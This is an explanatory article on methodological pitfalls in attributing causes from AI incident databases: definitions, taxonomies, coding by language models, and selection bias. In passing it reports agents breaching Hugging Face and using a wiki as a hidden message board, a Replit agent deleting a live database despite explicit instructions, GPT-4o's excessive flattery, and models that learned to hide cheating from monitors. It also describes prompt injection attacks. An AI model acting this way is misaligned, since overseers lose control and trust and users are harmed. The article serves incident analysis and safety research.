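# Methodological pitfalls in attributing causes from small collections of AI incidents

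## AI incident records and the causal questions asked of them

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm or, under some definitions, near harm. The term covers very different events. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) treats both as incidents.

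People collect reports of AI incidents mainly to prevent repeats. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) traces the best-known collection, the AI Incident Database (AIID), back to a 2018 spreadsheet. Its founders were inspired partly by the shared catalogue of software flaws that security engineers use, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). Prevention requires some idea of why the harm happened, so researchers label incidents by cause and draw conclusions from the labels. They often work from few cases and second-hand accounts, and the word "cause" has more than one meaning.

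### Where the definitions part ways

The AIID's editors accept any alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important role. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) count an event as near harm only if the system helped create a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm and something outside the system broke the chain. A case in which a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power qualifies. A case in which a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because a built-in safeguard contained the event.

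The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event that has led, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, which includes near misses.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) points out that the European Union's 2024 AI Act does not define "incident" on its own. The Act's reporting duties apply to a "serious incident", one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues conclude in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*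 (2026) that this definition, like the OECD's, excludes near misses.

In an example from the AI Incident Database (AIID) guide, the victim of a voice-cloning scam is about to transfer money when a bank employee intervenes. This is an incident under the AIID's definition, a hazard under the OECD's, and not a serious incident under the EU AI Act. Other schemes fall in between. California's frontier AI law, for instance, mostly requires actual harm, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents and note that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Even with a definition, coders may be unable to apply it. In an early set of 100 labelled cases from the AIID, 41 had caused harm,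 15 were near misses, and 44 were unclear.

These boundaries limit the causal questions that researchers can answer with a collection. To find out whether a safeguard prevents harm, a researcher needs cases in which it worked, and the AIID's rule excludes most of those. Under the Commission's draft, harm should count only if people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and not if the incident came from unexpected user errors. A collection assembled under that rule would contain few incidents due to user error, however common they were.

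### Who collects incidents, and from what

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors decide what to do with it. Most submissions are news articles; the rest include academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in mid-2026, drawn from 5,866 submissions. 123 named contributors had supplied 84 percent of those submissions. Several reports can document one incident, and by May 2026 the database held 6,173 reports.

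The OECD's monitor is almost fully automated. A news intelligence service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, and write the summaries. About 1,000 AI-related events a day produce around ten entries. In mid-2026 the monitor contained 14,530 entries (9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards), ten times the AIID's total.

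That ratio is weak evidence of how much more harm the OECD has found. Mengesha and colleagues searched a downloaded portion of the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or suicide, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. This is partly because articles about the same case are likely to become separate entries if they appear outside a four-day window. In the AIID, by contrast, a single entry may cover hundreds of instances of harm.

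A third public collection, the AIAAIC repository (short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), also relies on human curation. Allmendinger and colleagues took the records of all three as they stood in September 2026, screened the OECD's entries for actual harm and for a contribution by an AI system, and merged duplicates. They arrived at 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC together and 6,129 from the OECD monitor. This is probably the best available figure for the size of the public record, and is well below the monitor's own total.

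Regulators are starting to collect reports too, but outsiders will see little of them. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU authorities have no mandate to pool or publish the reports they receive, and that California's law does not require public disclosure. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the start date of the obligations for many high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. For now, public arguments about the causes of AI incidents depend on journalism, court papers and whatever developers decide to publish.

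### The small collections behind causal claims

Claims about what causes AI incidents seldom rest on thousands of records. Many rest on developers' own disclosures, which in 2026 became an important source on AI agents, programs that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. These disclosures tend to describe single events. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed its agents' July breach of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face both publicly and to the EU's AI Office. In September, OpenAI confirmed another episode, in which agents had used a dormant wiki as a message board. Hennis (2026) argues in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that the law would not have required OpenAI to report that episode. A developer's disclosure can contain internal detail that no journalist could obtain,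 but the developer chooses which events to describe and is usually the first to explain them.

Researchers' sets are larger, typically between 20 and 200 cases. When the AIID held just over 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues reported that 188 had labels for technical causes of failure and 214 had labels for types of harm. Careful labelling by cause is slow, and the reports often contain little detail. For example, Paeth and colleagues observe that reports of crashes involving the same model of self-driving car often lack the technical details that would distinguish one crash from another. In MIT's tracker, a language model labels AIID incidents and lists possible causes for each. This removes the manual labour, but the model's only source is the same reports.

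### Cause, contributing factor and root cause

A factor is usually said to have caused an event if, all else unchanged, the event would not have happened without it. Lawyers call this counterfactual definition the but-for test. AIID editors apply a version of it before they admit a case, asking whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. The European Commission's draft uses a similar test, under which it is enough that the harm would more probably than not have been avoided. The test has a well-known gap when two failures were each sufficient to cause the event. Removing either one would not have prevented it, so the test counts neither as a cause.

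Every AIID record therefore involves a causal judgement that the AI system made a difference. Atherton and McGregor stress that the system need not be the sole or dominant cause, and that a record is not a finding of technical causation. The judgement also does not identify which feature of the system, or of the people and software around it, made the difference.

In a hypothetical incident, an engineer asks an AI agent to empty a test database but pastes in the address of the company's live database by mistake. The agent lists what it is about to delete and asks for approval. She approves without reading the list closely, and the agent deletes the customer records. The records would have survived if she had pasted the right address, if she had read the list closely, or if the agent's password had opened only the test database. The wrong address, the careless approval and the password's broad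 access are therefore all contributing factors, meaning conditions without which the harm would have been less likely. Most incidents have several. The agent ran on an older model, but that was not a contributing factor because a newer model would also have carried out an explicit and approved instruction.

A root cause is the factor that investigators name as the fundamental reason for an event. Suppose an investigator asks why the engineer pasted the wrong address, and learns that the two addresses differ by a single character. The investigator traces this to the company's naming rules, and then to a manager who never set aside time to change them. All of these factors pass the but-for test about equally well. The investigator has to stop somewhere, and the factor they stop at becomes the root cause.

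Reporting forms handle the distinction differently. According to Sidhu and colleagues, reporters using the OECD's framework state whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can choose categories such as overreliance and human error. On the European Commission's template, reporters describe what went wrong with the system and give the likely cause, leaving definitive root causes to a final report. Someone filling in the Commission's template for the deleted database would have trouble saying what went wrong with the system, since the agent did what the engineer told it to do.

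### Three questions in one phrase

People who ask for "the cause" of AI incidents may want to know what produced a particular event, what tends to produce events of that kind, or what share of all such events a factor explains. Sidhu and colleagues separate the causal analysis of a single incident from the analysis of patterns across many, which distinguishes the first question from the other two. The second and third questions are also separate and can have different answers.

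Suppose someone could observe 100,000 runs of such agents at many companies, and that 100 of these runs, including the engineer's, ended with the deletion of a live database. These numbers are invented.

| Factor | Runs with the factor | Deletions in those runs | Risk compared with other runs | Share of all deletions explained | Needed for the engineer's deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live address pasted by mistake | 1,000 | 3 | 3 times | 2% | Yes |
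| Older model | 1,000 | 10 | 11 times | 9% | No |
| No approval step | 50,000 | 80 | 4 times | 60% | No |

The wrong address, the engineer's hasty approval and a password that granted too much access together caused the deletion. The older model was present but made no difference, and a missing approval step cannot be to blame, since the agent asked for approval.

On these figures, the older model is the factor that most tends to produce deletions. One in a hundred of its runs ended in a deletion, 11 times the rate in other runs.

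The share a factor explains depends on how common the factor is and how much it raises the risk. If *p* is the proportion of runs with the factor and *R* is the risk in those runs divided by the risk in the others, the share is *p*(*R* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*R* − 1)). For the missing approval step, *p* is 0.5 and *R* is 4, which gives 1.5 / 2.5, or 60 percent. For the older model, the risk is much higher, but *p* is 0.01, so the share is about 9 percent. The formula gives a causal share only if runs with and without the factor are otherwise alike. The shares don't have to add up to 100 percent, because a deletion that needed two factors counts towards both.

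Two companies could respond differently and both truthfully say they had dealt with the cause. A company that wanted to prevent an exact repeat would make its addresses easier to tell apart, while one that wanted the largest fall in deletions across the industry would push for approval steps.

An incident collection would contain only the 100 deletions. A researcher could see that 80 of them happened without an approval step, but could not calculate from this that the missing step explained 60 percent of the deletions. If 80 percent of all runs had lacked an approval step, its absence would have explained none of the deletions. Answering the second and third questions requires information about the runs in which nothing went wrong.

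### From event to causal claim

A published claim about the cause of an AI incident depends on the work of several people, and increasingly of several language models. Someone first has to notice the harm, connect it with an AI system and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach somebody willing to report it, and the people who run a database have to find the report and decide that it fits their definition of an incident. Mengesha and colleagues describe these stages as a funnel of successive filters. Next, a coder, who may be a person or a language model, reads the report, which was usually written after the outcome was known, and assigns labels from an incident taxonomy, a fixed set of categories for causes or harms. Finally, an analyst selects a set of labelled incidents, counts or compares them, and states a conclusion about what caused one event, what tends to cause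 such events, or how many of them a factor explains.

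## How incident taxonomies assign causes

A coder usually has a few news articles and a list of permitted labels, and the list limits what causes the coder can record. Incident 72 in the AI Incident Database (AIID) is a useful test of any such list, because two separate things had to go wrong. In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself leaning against a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him. A 2017 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, *"Good morning" considered dangerous*, quotes a Haaretz report that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the caption before the arrest. According to a press account in the AIID, officers questioned the man for several hours before they realised their mistake.

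With a correct translation, or a glance from someone who read Arabic, the arrest would probably not have happened. Both failures are contributing factors.

### Goals, methods and failures

The AIID's scheme for technical causes is the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF). Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed it for incidents whose exact causes outsiders seldom know. Coders record what the system was for, how its developers built it, and which technical fault led to the harm. The designers expected that coders would nearly always know the goal and could often find out the method, but that the fault would take expert analysis. The procedure has six steps:

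1. The coder reads the reports and labels the system's goal. For incident 72 this is "Translation".
2. The coder retrieves earlier incidents with the same goal, along with the methods that coders assigned to them.
3. The coder gathers what specialists know about such systems and their usual weaknesses.
4. From the reports, the goal, the earlier labels and the specialist knowledge, the coder infers the likely method. News stories about a bad translation rarely describe the software's design.
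5. The coder searches the database again, this time by method.
6. The coder infers the technical failure from everything gathered so far, including the failures that coders assigned to the earlier incidents.

The coder marks each label "known" or "potential", links it to passages in the reports, and can add a comment explaining why. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a "known" failure as one that almost certainly contributed to what went wrong, and a "potential" failure as one that probably did.

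For incident 72, the sixth step is the hardest. Language Log's readers proposed several explanations. The software might have translated through English because it had too little Arabic–Hebrew text to learn from. The colloquial greeting might have been rare in the training texts. The software might have swapped a letter, which would turn the verb into "slaughter", or chosen an obscure dictionary sense, "to attack in the morning". These explanations would require different repairs. A GMF coder could enter more than one of them as "potential" and explain why, but no one outside Facebook could responsibly do much more.

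The coder of incident 72 could not record the officers' failure to check, because GMF's failure labels cover only technical faults. A researcher who searched those labels for ways to prevent a similar incident would find suggestions about translation software but none about police procedure. Paeth and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with deepfakes and other malicious uses, where the AI system may have worked as its makers intended.

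### How much of GMF is inference

In the first trial, in 2022, expert coders labelled 41 incidents, 12.4 percent of the database at the time. They assigned an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 technical failures to each incident, and marked 51 percent of the labels as "potential". That percentage probably understates the uncertainty about causes, because it includes the goals. If none of the goal labels were "potential", about 61 percent of the method and failure labels were.

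The most recent published total appears to be the 188 incidents that Paeth and colleagues reported in 2024. That would be 13 percent of the 1,460 incidents in the database in mid-2026, almost the same share as in the trial. The database's own page gives counts for the commonest labels but no total. In July 2026 the commonest failure labels were these:

| "Known" failure | Incidents | "Potential" failure | Incidents |
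|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization failure | 68 | Limited dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | Distributional bias | 25 |
| Lack of transparency | 42 | Generalization failure | 24 |
| Distributional bias | 39 | Incomplete data attribute capture | 20 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

A researcher who ignored the coders' confidence labels could report 64 incidents involving distributional bias (roughly, skewed training data), although the coders were nearly certain about only 39 of them. Even the label "known" means only that a coder was confident, not that the developer or an investigator had confirmed the fault.

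Some of the labels also explain less than they seem to. "Generalization failure" means that a system handled its training examples but failed on new ones, which narrows down the problem without explaining why the system failed. Applying "misinformation generation hazard" to a chatbot that produced misinformation comes close to restating the harm.

GMF handles uncertainty better than most schemes for labelling AI incidents. Coders can record several causes, show which words in a report led them to each one, and mark each as nearly certain or an informed guess. Someone with better evidence can then see the original reasoning and upgrade or downgrade the label. Researchers who download only the labels and count them lose most of this information.

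### When earlier labels become evidence

Using past incidents to interpret a new one is reasonable. If sparse training data caused most earlier translation errors, it is a sensible first guess when a report of a new error contains no technical detail. This becomes a problem when researchers treat the resulting labels as independent observations.

Suppose coders label three translation incidents "limited dataset" based on an expert's hunch. The report of a fourth incident doesn't describe the software's design. Its coder retrieves the first three, finds the same label on all of them, and adds it to the fourth as "potential". A researcher can now report that all four translation failures involved limited data, and the next coder has a stronger precedent to follow, even though the only evidence is still the expert's hunch.

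In Pittaras and McGregor's notation, the coder infers the failure *F* from the incident reports *I*, the goal *G*, the method *M*, the earlier failure labels *F*<sub>H</sub> and the technical community's knowledge *T*. When the reports contain no evidence about the fault, the coder can base the new label only on the other four inputs. The label then adds no information about how often the fault occurs, but it joins *F*<sub>H</sub> and becomes part of the basis for labeling the next incident.

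Pólya's urn, a simple model from probability theory, shows how much early labels could influence later ones. Suppose the database starts with one incident labelled A and one labelled B. Each later coder has no technical evidence and picks A with a probability equal to A's current share of the labels. As labels accumulate, A's share settles at a level that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. The large dataset would then have a stable pattern that came mostly from the first few picks.

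The effect is probably much weaker among real GMF coders than in the model, because real coders also have the reports and specialist knowledge, which should make their labels more accurate. Pittaras and McGregor did not measure the effect. An analyst could partly correct for it by using the GMF comment fields to discard every label justified only by earlier incidents, but this works only if coders recorded their reasons fully.

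### The MIT causal taxonomy

The AIID also labels incidents with a causal taxonomy that MIT researchers developed for their AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks described in other people's documents. The taxonomy sorts those descriptions by the entity responsible, the intent and the timing. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines the entity as who or what "is presented as the main cause of the risk". That wording suits a catalogue of what documents contain, but when coders apply it to incidents, they record how the reports present the cause.

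By July 2026 the database held these labels for 988 incidents, about two thirds of its total:

| Field | Labels |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
| Timing | After deployment 958, before deployment 22, other 8 |

The first row attributes 71 percent of incidents to AI systems and 28 percent to people, but the definitions of these two causes overlap. AI is the main cause when the harm arises from the system's own actions, "such as generating harmful content", and humans are the main cause when it arises from "improper use of AI systems". A fraudster's deepfake video fits both descriptions. The counts suggest that coders often chose AI in such cases. At least 127 of the 416 intentional incidents must have AI as their main cause, even if every incident with a human or "other" cause was intentional. Some of these may involve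 systems that somebody built to deceive, but many are probably scams and fakes.

The timing row is even less informative about causes. Most incidents in the AIID become known because a system in use harmed someone, so it is unsurprising that 97 percent are labelled "after deployment". The fault in Facebook's translator probably originated when engineers built or trained it, but news reports describe a later arrest.

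A language model assigns the labels. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original procedure, in which a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet read all the reports on an incident, summarised them and chose the categories. The tool stored a short justification for each choice and rated whether the reports contained enough information. These safeguards are useful, but the model had to choose a single category in each field. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2026) explains that the team was still using this rule when it compared several models with human reviewers. The team told the reviewers to rely only on the raw reports and ignore anything else they knew about the incident. Agreement between a model and the reviewers could therefore show that the model read the reports as people do, but not that the reports were right.

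Incident 72 shows how much the entity label can depend on phrasing. The AIID titles it "Facebook translates 'good morning' into 'attack them', leading to arrest", which presents the software as the cause. The Haaretz article begins with the police, who mistakenly arrested a man because they relied on automatic translation. Coders who agree on the facts could defend "AI" based on the title or "human" based on the article. The other two labels would most likely be "unintentional" and "after deployment". Together, the three labels would fit thousands of possible incidents and leave out both the faulty translation and the lack of a check.

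The labels are still useful for sorting incidents and for studying how people report them. The MIT AI Risk Repository finds that the share of incidents attributed to humans rather than AI rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The entity field doesn't show whether this happened because people misused AI more, journalists took more interest in misuse, or reporters became more inclined to blame the person using the tool.

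### Causes of incidents involving AI agents

Investigators of aircraft accidents often sort causes by level, from the pilot's error back to supervision and company policy. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt this approach to AI agents. They treat an incident as the end of a chain and look for three kinds of cause:

- **System factors** come from the agent's development and stay the same wherever people use it. They include training data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the "scaffolding", the code that connects the model to its tools.
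- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular use, such as an ambiguous task, a tool with excessive access, or a web page with malicious instructions hidden in it.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures by the agent to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. They come closest to the harm, but arise from system and contextual factors.

In the invented case of the deleted customer records, the mistaken address and the password that opened the live database are contextual factors. An approval message that made the address easy to overlook would be a system factor, because it comes from the scaffolding. There may be no cognitive error, since the agent did what the engineer had asked and approved. The engineer's hasty approval could count as a contextual factor, but it is harder to classify because the framework focuses more on the agent and its surroundings than on the judgement of the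 person supervising it.

Ezell and colleagues accept that the categories overlap, and advise analysts to put a factor wherever it best helps them find a remedy. They treat the categories as a source of hypotheses, which investigators then have to test against three kinds of evidence:

- activity logs, including the user's instructions and the agent's written reasoning;
- documentation of the system and access to it;
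- information about the agent's tools.

In the database case, the log would contain the pasted address and the approval, and the tool records would show what the password gave access to, but a news article might include none of this.

Good records don't always establish an incident's cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company had its own training records, but said only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to produce the flattery. An agent's written reasoning can also mislead. Ezell and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers penalised models for reasoning about how to cheat, and the models learned to hide the behaviour. A log with no sign of a motive is therefore weak evidence that the agent had none.

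*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) applies a detailed scheme to public information about agents. Its 487 records cover events disclosed from 2022 to 2026. The coders separated incidents with actual harm from demonstrations by security researchers, and recorded the AI's role in each event. The agent itself acted in 380 records, the AI was the target in 69, a person acted on the AI's output in 36, and a source only got a response from the AI in 2. Other fields cover how the event began, how independently the agent was working, what it could do, which safeguards were present, and what followed.

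In one record, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes and despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Kumar and colleagues code the agent as "semi-autonomous" because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each, but was working on a task the user had delegated. They base this label on what the agent did in the event, not on how the product was marketed.

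The registry's coding is far more informative about mechanism than a choice between "AI" and "human". Its coders also enter "unknown" when a source lacks the information, which shows where public information is missing. The sources do not establish how the safeguards performed in 390 of the 487 records, and the extent of the agent's access to its tools is unknown in all 487. If the hypothetical database deletion were in the registry, a researcher could probably learn that the agent had acted without any attacker, but not that its password gave it more access than it needed.

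The registry also labels 451 of the records using a list of ten security risks for agents published by the software-security organisation OWASP, with an average of 2.14 labels per labelled record. Kumar and colleagues assigned some of these labels by rules based on other fields in the same record, so an association between a risk label and a particular kind of trigger might only reflect the rule. Each record must also have a supporting quotation, but Kumar and colleagues point out that this proves only that a source made a claim. They rule out using the registry to estimate causal effects because it has no counts of ordinary agent use and no comparable systems without the suspected cause.

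### What official forms ask about causes

Official forms could supply some of the missing evidence, because developers have access to logs that journalists lack. The European Commission's draft *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) collects causes in open text boxes. Initial and follow-up reports give the likely cause and the preliminary results and conclusions of the provider's own investigation. The final report gives the provider's evaluation of "possible root causes /causative factors". The plural allows for several causes, but the form has no separate fields for the system's instructions, tools or logs.

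The form ends with a disclaimer that submitting it does not represent a conclusion that the AI system failed, caused the incident, or contributed to it. This probably makes providers more willing to report. It also means that a count of causes in these reports would show only what providers think caused the incidents.

The OECD's form is more structured. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 questions, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory question is how the AI system relates to the incident, and reporters can tick as many answers as apply. Besides the options already mentioned, such as a direct cause or human error, they can report that the system missed a problem it should have handled, that someone misused it on purpose, or that it broke the law.

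Optional questions cover whether the incident was linked to the training data, the model, the interaction of several AI systems, or unintended use. For incident 72, a reporter could tick both "direct cause" for the translation and "overreliance" for the police.

The answers still need careful reading. The OECD defines a direct cause as the "primary reason" for an incident and a contributing factor as one with a supportive or secondary role. Reporters therefore have to rank causes, even though either a correct translation or the missing check would have prevented the arrest. The form is also open to anyone, including people with only partial knowledge. Two reporters may give different answers if only one of them has seen the logs and the other is relying on news reports.

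The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed components for a mandatory reporting scheme. According to Sidhu and colleagues, both CSET and the OECD try to capture causes through comprehensive categories from the outset. CSET also wants documents such as model cards and datasheets, in which developers describe a model and its data. These documents would help an investigator check a suspected system factor but not show what happened during a particular run.

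The EU AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). This passage does not mention causes. According to Ezell and colleagues, the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice for these developers also called for an account of the chain of events and a root cause analysis. But the EU had not explained how to conduct the analysis or what information to base it on, so each developer would decide where the analysis stops.

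These differences matter when researchers combine records. Suppose a data scientist trains a model on flawed data and the model then makes harmful predictions. A GMF coder would record a technical failure such as "limited dataset". Under the MIT definitions, choosing poor training data is a human cause, although a report focused on the predictions could lead a coder to choose "AI". On the OECD's form, a coder would record a developer's error and an indirect link, while Ezell and colleagues would class the data as a system factor. A researcher who pooled these labels could count the same event as evidence of either technical failure or human error.

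## Which incidents enter a collection

Coders can only label the incidents in their collection. If one cause tends to produce events that journalists like to write about and another does not, the first cause will be overrepresented in the tally even if every label is correct.

### Three quantities behind one count

The number of incidents in a collection, *N*, is the product of three quantities:

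*N* = *E* × *h* × *p*

Here *E* is exposure, the number of opportunities for harm, such as conversations with a chatbot. The harm per exposure, *h*, is the proportion of those opportunities that lead to harm. The last factor, *p*, is the probability that a harmful event ends up in the collection. Mengesha and colleagues warn that raw counts from any source mix all three.

Suppose a database contains 10 incidents involving a product from one year and 20 from the next. The count could have doubled because people used the product twice as much, because it became twice as dangerous, or because journalists became twice as likely to report its failures. It would also double if use quadrupled, harm per use halved, and reporting stayed the same. The product would then be safer than before, although most people looking at the count would conclude the opposite.

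The change in the count therefore does not show how much the product's use, its danger, or its press coverage changed. Even an analyst who knows how much use has grown cannot tell whether the rest of the change came from the product or from the press. The distinction matters because engineers have something new to fix only if the product has become more dangerous.

### From harm to record

An event has to get past six filters to enter a public database: detection, disclosure, press coverage, language, submission and editorial acceptance.

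A fatal car crash is hard to miss, but other harms may go unnoticed and so are unlikely to enter a database. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes. The losses are spread thinly, no claimant can afford to sue, and the company eventually replaces the system without anyone having described the pattern. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, expect the AI Incident Database (AIID) to leave out harms that nobody has yet clearly described or investigated. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points to dependence on a chatbot and subtle persuasion, which build up slowly and rarely produce a single event to report.

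**Disclosure.** People who know about a harm often have reasons to keep quiet. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the securities filings of the listed companies involved, and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them. Some companies may have acknowledged incidents elsewhere, since these filings are meant for investors. The AIID has tried to collect official responses from developers and deployers, but of 163 reports that editors had tagged as responses, Richards and colleagues found only five that met the database's own definition, and none of the five contained enough technical detail to learn from. Even in aviation, where incident reporting is long established, pilots operating in Greece said in interviews cited by *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) that fear of blame, stigma and damage to their careers discourages reporting.

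**Press coverage.** According to Richards and colleagues, the incidents that appear in the media tend to be surprising or controversial, and coverage may favour some groups of victims over others. Mengesha and colleagues think an event is most likely to be covered if it is sudden, dramatic and obviously related to AI, and if the victim is vocal and has money. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) examined 600 American entries in the OECD's monitor that listed workers among those affected. The entries tended to concentrate in the arts, entertainment and recreation, and Ledford suspects that the monitor over-represents this sector because it relies on news. Strikes in Hollywood, partly over AI, attracted heavy coverage at the time.

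Richards and colleagues note that the AIID's reports are almost exclusively in English. Some contributors use translation software to search for stories in other languages, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, an incident is still more likely to be included if the victim speaks English. This probably also affects which companies appear. Allmendinger and colleagues expect the public databases to over-represent large, English-speaking ones.

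Only a very small fraction of the incidents reported in the media reach the AI Incident Database (AIID), according to Richards and colleagues, who studied the 962 incidents it held in March 2025. Most contributors had submitted a single report, but a handful had submitted hundreds, so a few people's interests have considerable influence on what the database contains. The most prolific contributors were current or former editors. Seven incidents involved police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings, and Richards and colleagues suspect that this partly reflects the efforts of a small team of editors. The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor measure of public interest. One prolific contributor described ending the search for more articles when new ones had nothing to add or when time ran out.

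AIID contributors need only a plausible argument that harm occurred, and the editors then try to separate discrete incidents from general stories. The OECD's automated monitor makes this separation less strictly. In August 2026 it turned a news story about another organisation's count of over 300 incidents into a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Some of those incidents may also have their own entries.

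Small differences at each filter can produce a large difference overall, because the probabilities multiply. If, hypothetically, incidents of one type have an 80 percent chance of passing each of the six filters, about 26 percent of them reach the database. If another type has a 50 percent chance each time, fewer than 2 percent do, so the first type is about 17 times as likely to appear. Nobody has measured the real percentages for AI incidents. Richards and colleagues cite a general finding from other fields that incident data reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur.

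### How selection changes the mix of causes

Suppose 1,000 incidents happen in a year. Cause X, say a dull error in office software, accounts for 900 of them, and cause Y, say a chatbot's shocking remark, accounts for the other 100. A database records 1 percent of the X incidents and 20 percent of the Y incidents, so it contains 9 X incidents and 20 Y incidents. An analyst who counted the labels would attribute 69 percent of incidents to Y, when the true share is 10 percent.

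The size of the distortion depends on the ratio between the two recording rates:

recorded ratio of Y to X = true ratio of Y to X × (*p*<sub>Y</sub> / *p*<sub>X</sub>)

In the example, the true ratio is 1 to 9. Multiplying by 20 gives 20 to 9.

Collecting more incidents in the same way would not correct this error. If 100,000 incidents occurred, the database would hold 900 from X and 2,000 from Y, and Y's share would still be 69 percent. The larger sample would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong figure. To correct it, the analyst would have to divide each count by its recording rate, which is usually unknown.

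Changes in reporting can also look like changes in causes. If journalists became more interested in office software and the database recorded 4 percent of X incidents, it would contain 36 of them and the same 20 from Y. Y's share would drop from 69 to 36 percent even though the incidents themselves had not changed.

Trends in the mix of labels are difficult to interpret. The MIT AI Risk Repository finds that, between 2021 and 2025, the share of AIID incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell, while the share associated with fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of the reported incidents. A real increase in AI-assisted fraud probably explains part of this shift. The falling share of capability failures is much weaker evidence that AI systems have become more reliable, because such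 failures may have increased more slowly than scams or become too familiar to make the news.

### Demonstrated attacks and actual harm

Selection changed the apparent causes in one collection of incidents involving AI agents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) presents ROGUE-AI, a system that finds reported incidents and rebuilds some of them to test the suspected cause. It collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. The researchers chose which incidents to rebuild from a pool of 199 of these, limited to verified events in which an action the agent chose had caused the harm.

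The most common root cause in the pool is an "untrusted instruction". This usually means prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent obeys them. Untrusted instructions account for 82 of the 199 incidents (41 percent), about three times as many as any other cause.

The pool combines four types of evidence. In 72 incidents, an agent caused harm in ordinary use. Another 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products, 28 come from developers' own evaluations, and 10 are attack campaigns described in threat reports. Prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrations but only 2 of the 72 cases of harm in ordinary use.

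| Root cause | All 199 incidents | The 72 with harm in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | 82 (41%) | 2 (3%) |
| Unchecked authority: the agent took a drastic step without confirmation or limits | 27 (14%) | 21 (29%) |
| Goal overreach: the agent went beyond its task | 27 (14%) | 10 (14%) |
| Wrong target: the agent acted on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount | 25 (13%) | 23 (32%) |
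| Instruction disregard: the agent broke an explicit rule | 8 (4%) | 7 (10%) |
| Other | 30 (15%) | 9 (13%) |

Of the 72 cases of actual harm, 62 involved no attacker, and the most common problems were agents that acted on the wrong target or had too much authority. A company that set its priorities by the first column would concentrate on attackers instead.

Demonstrations by security researchers are useful because they show what an attacker could do to products that people already use. They are a poor guide to how often attacks happen, because the researchers choose what to demonstrate and look for attacks that work.

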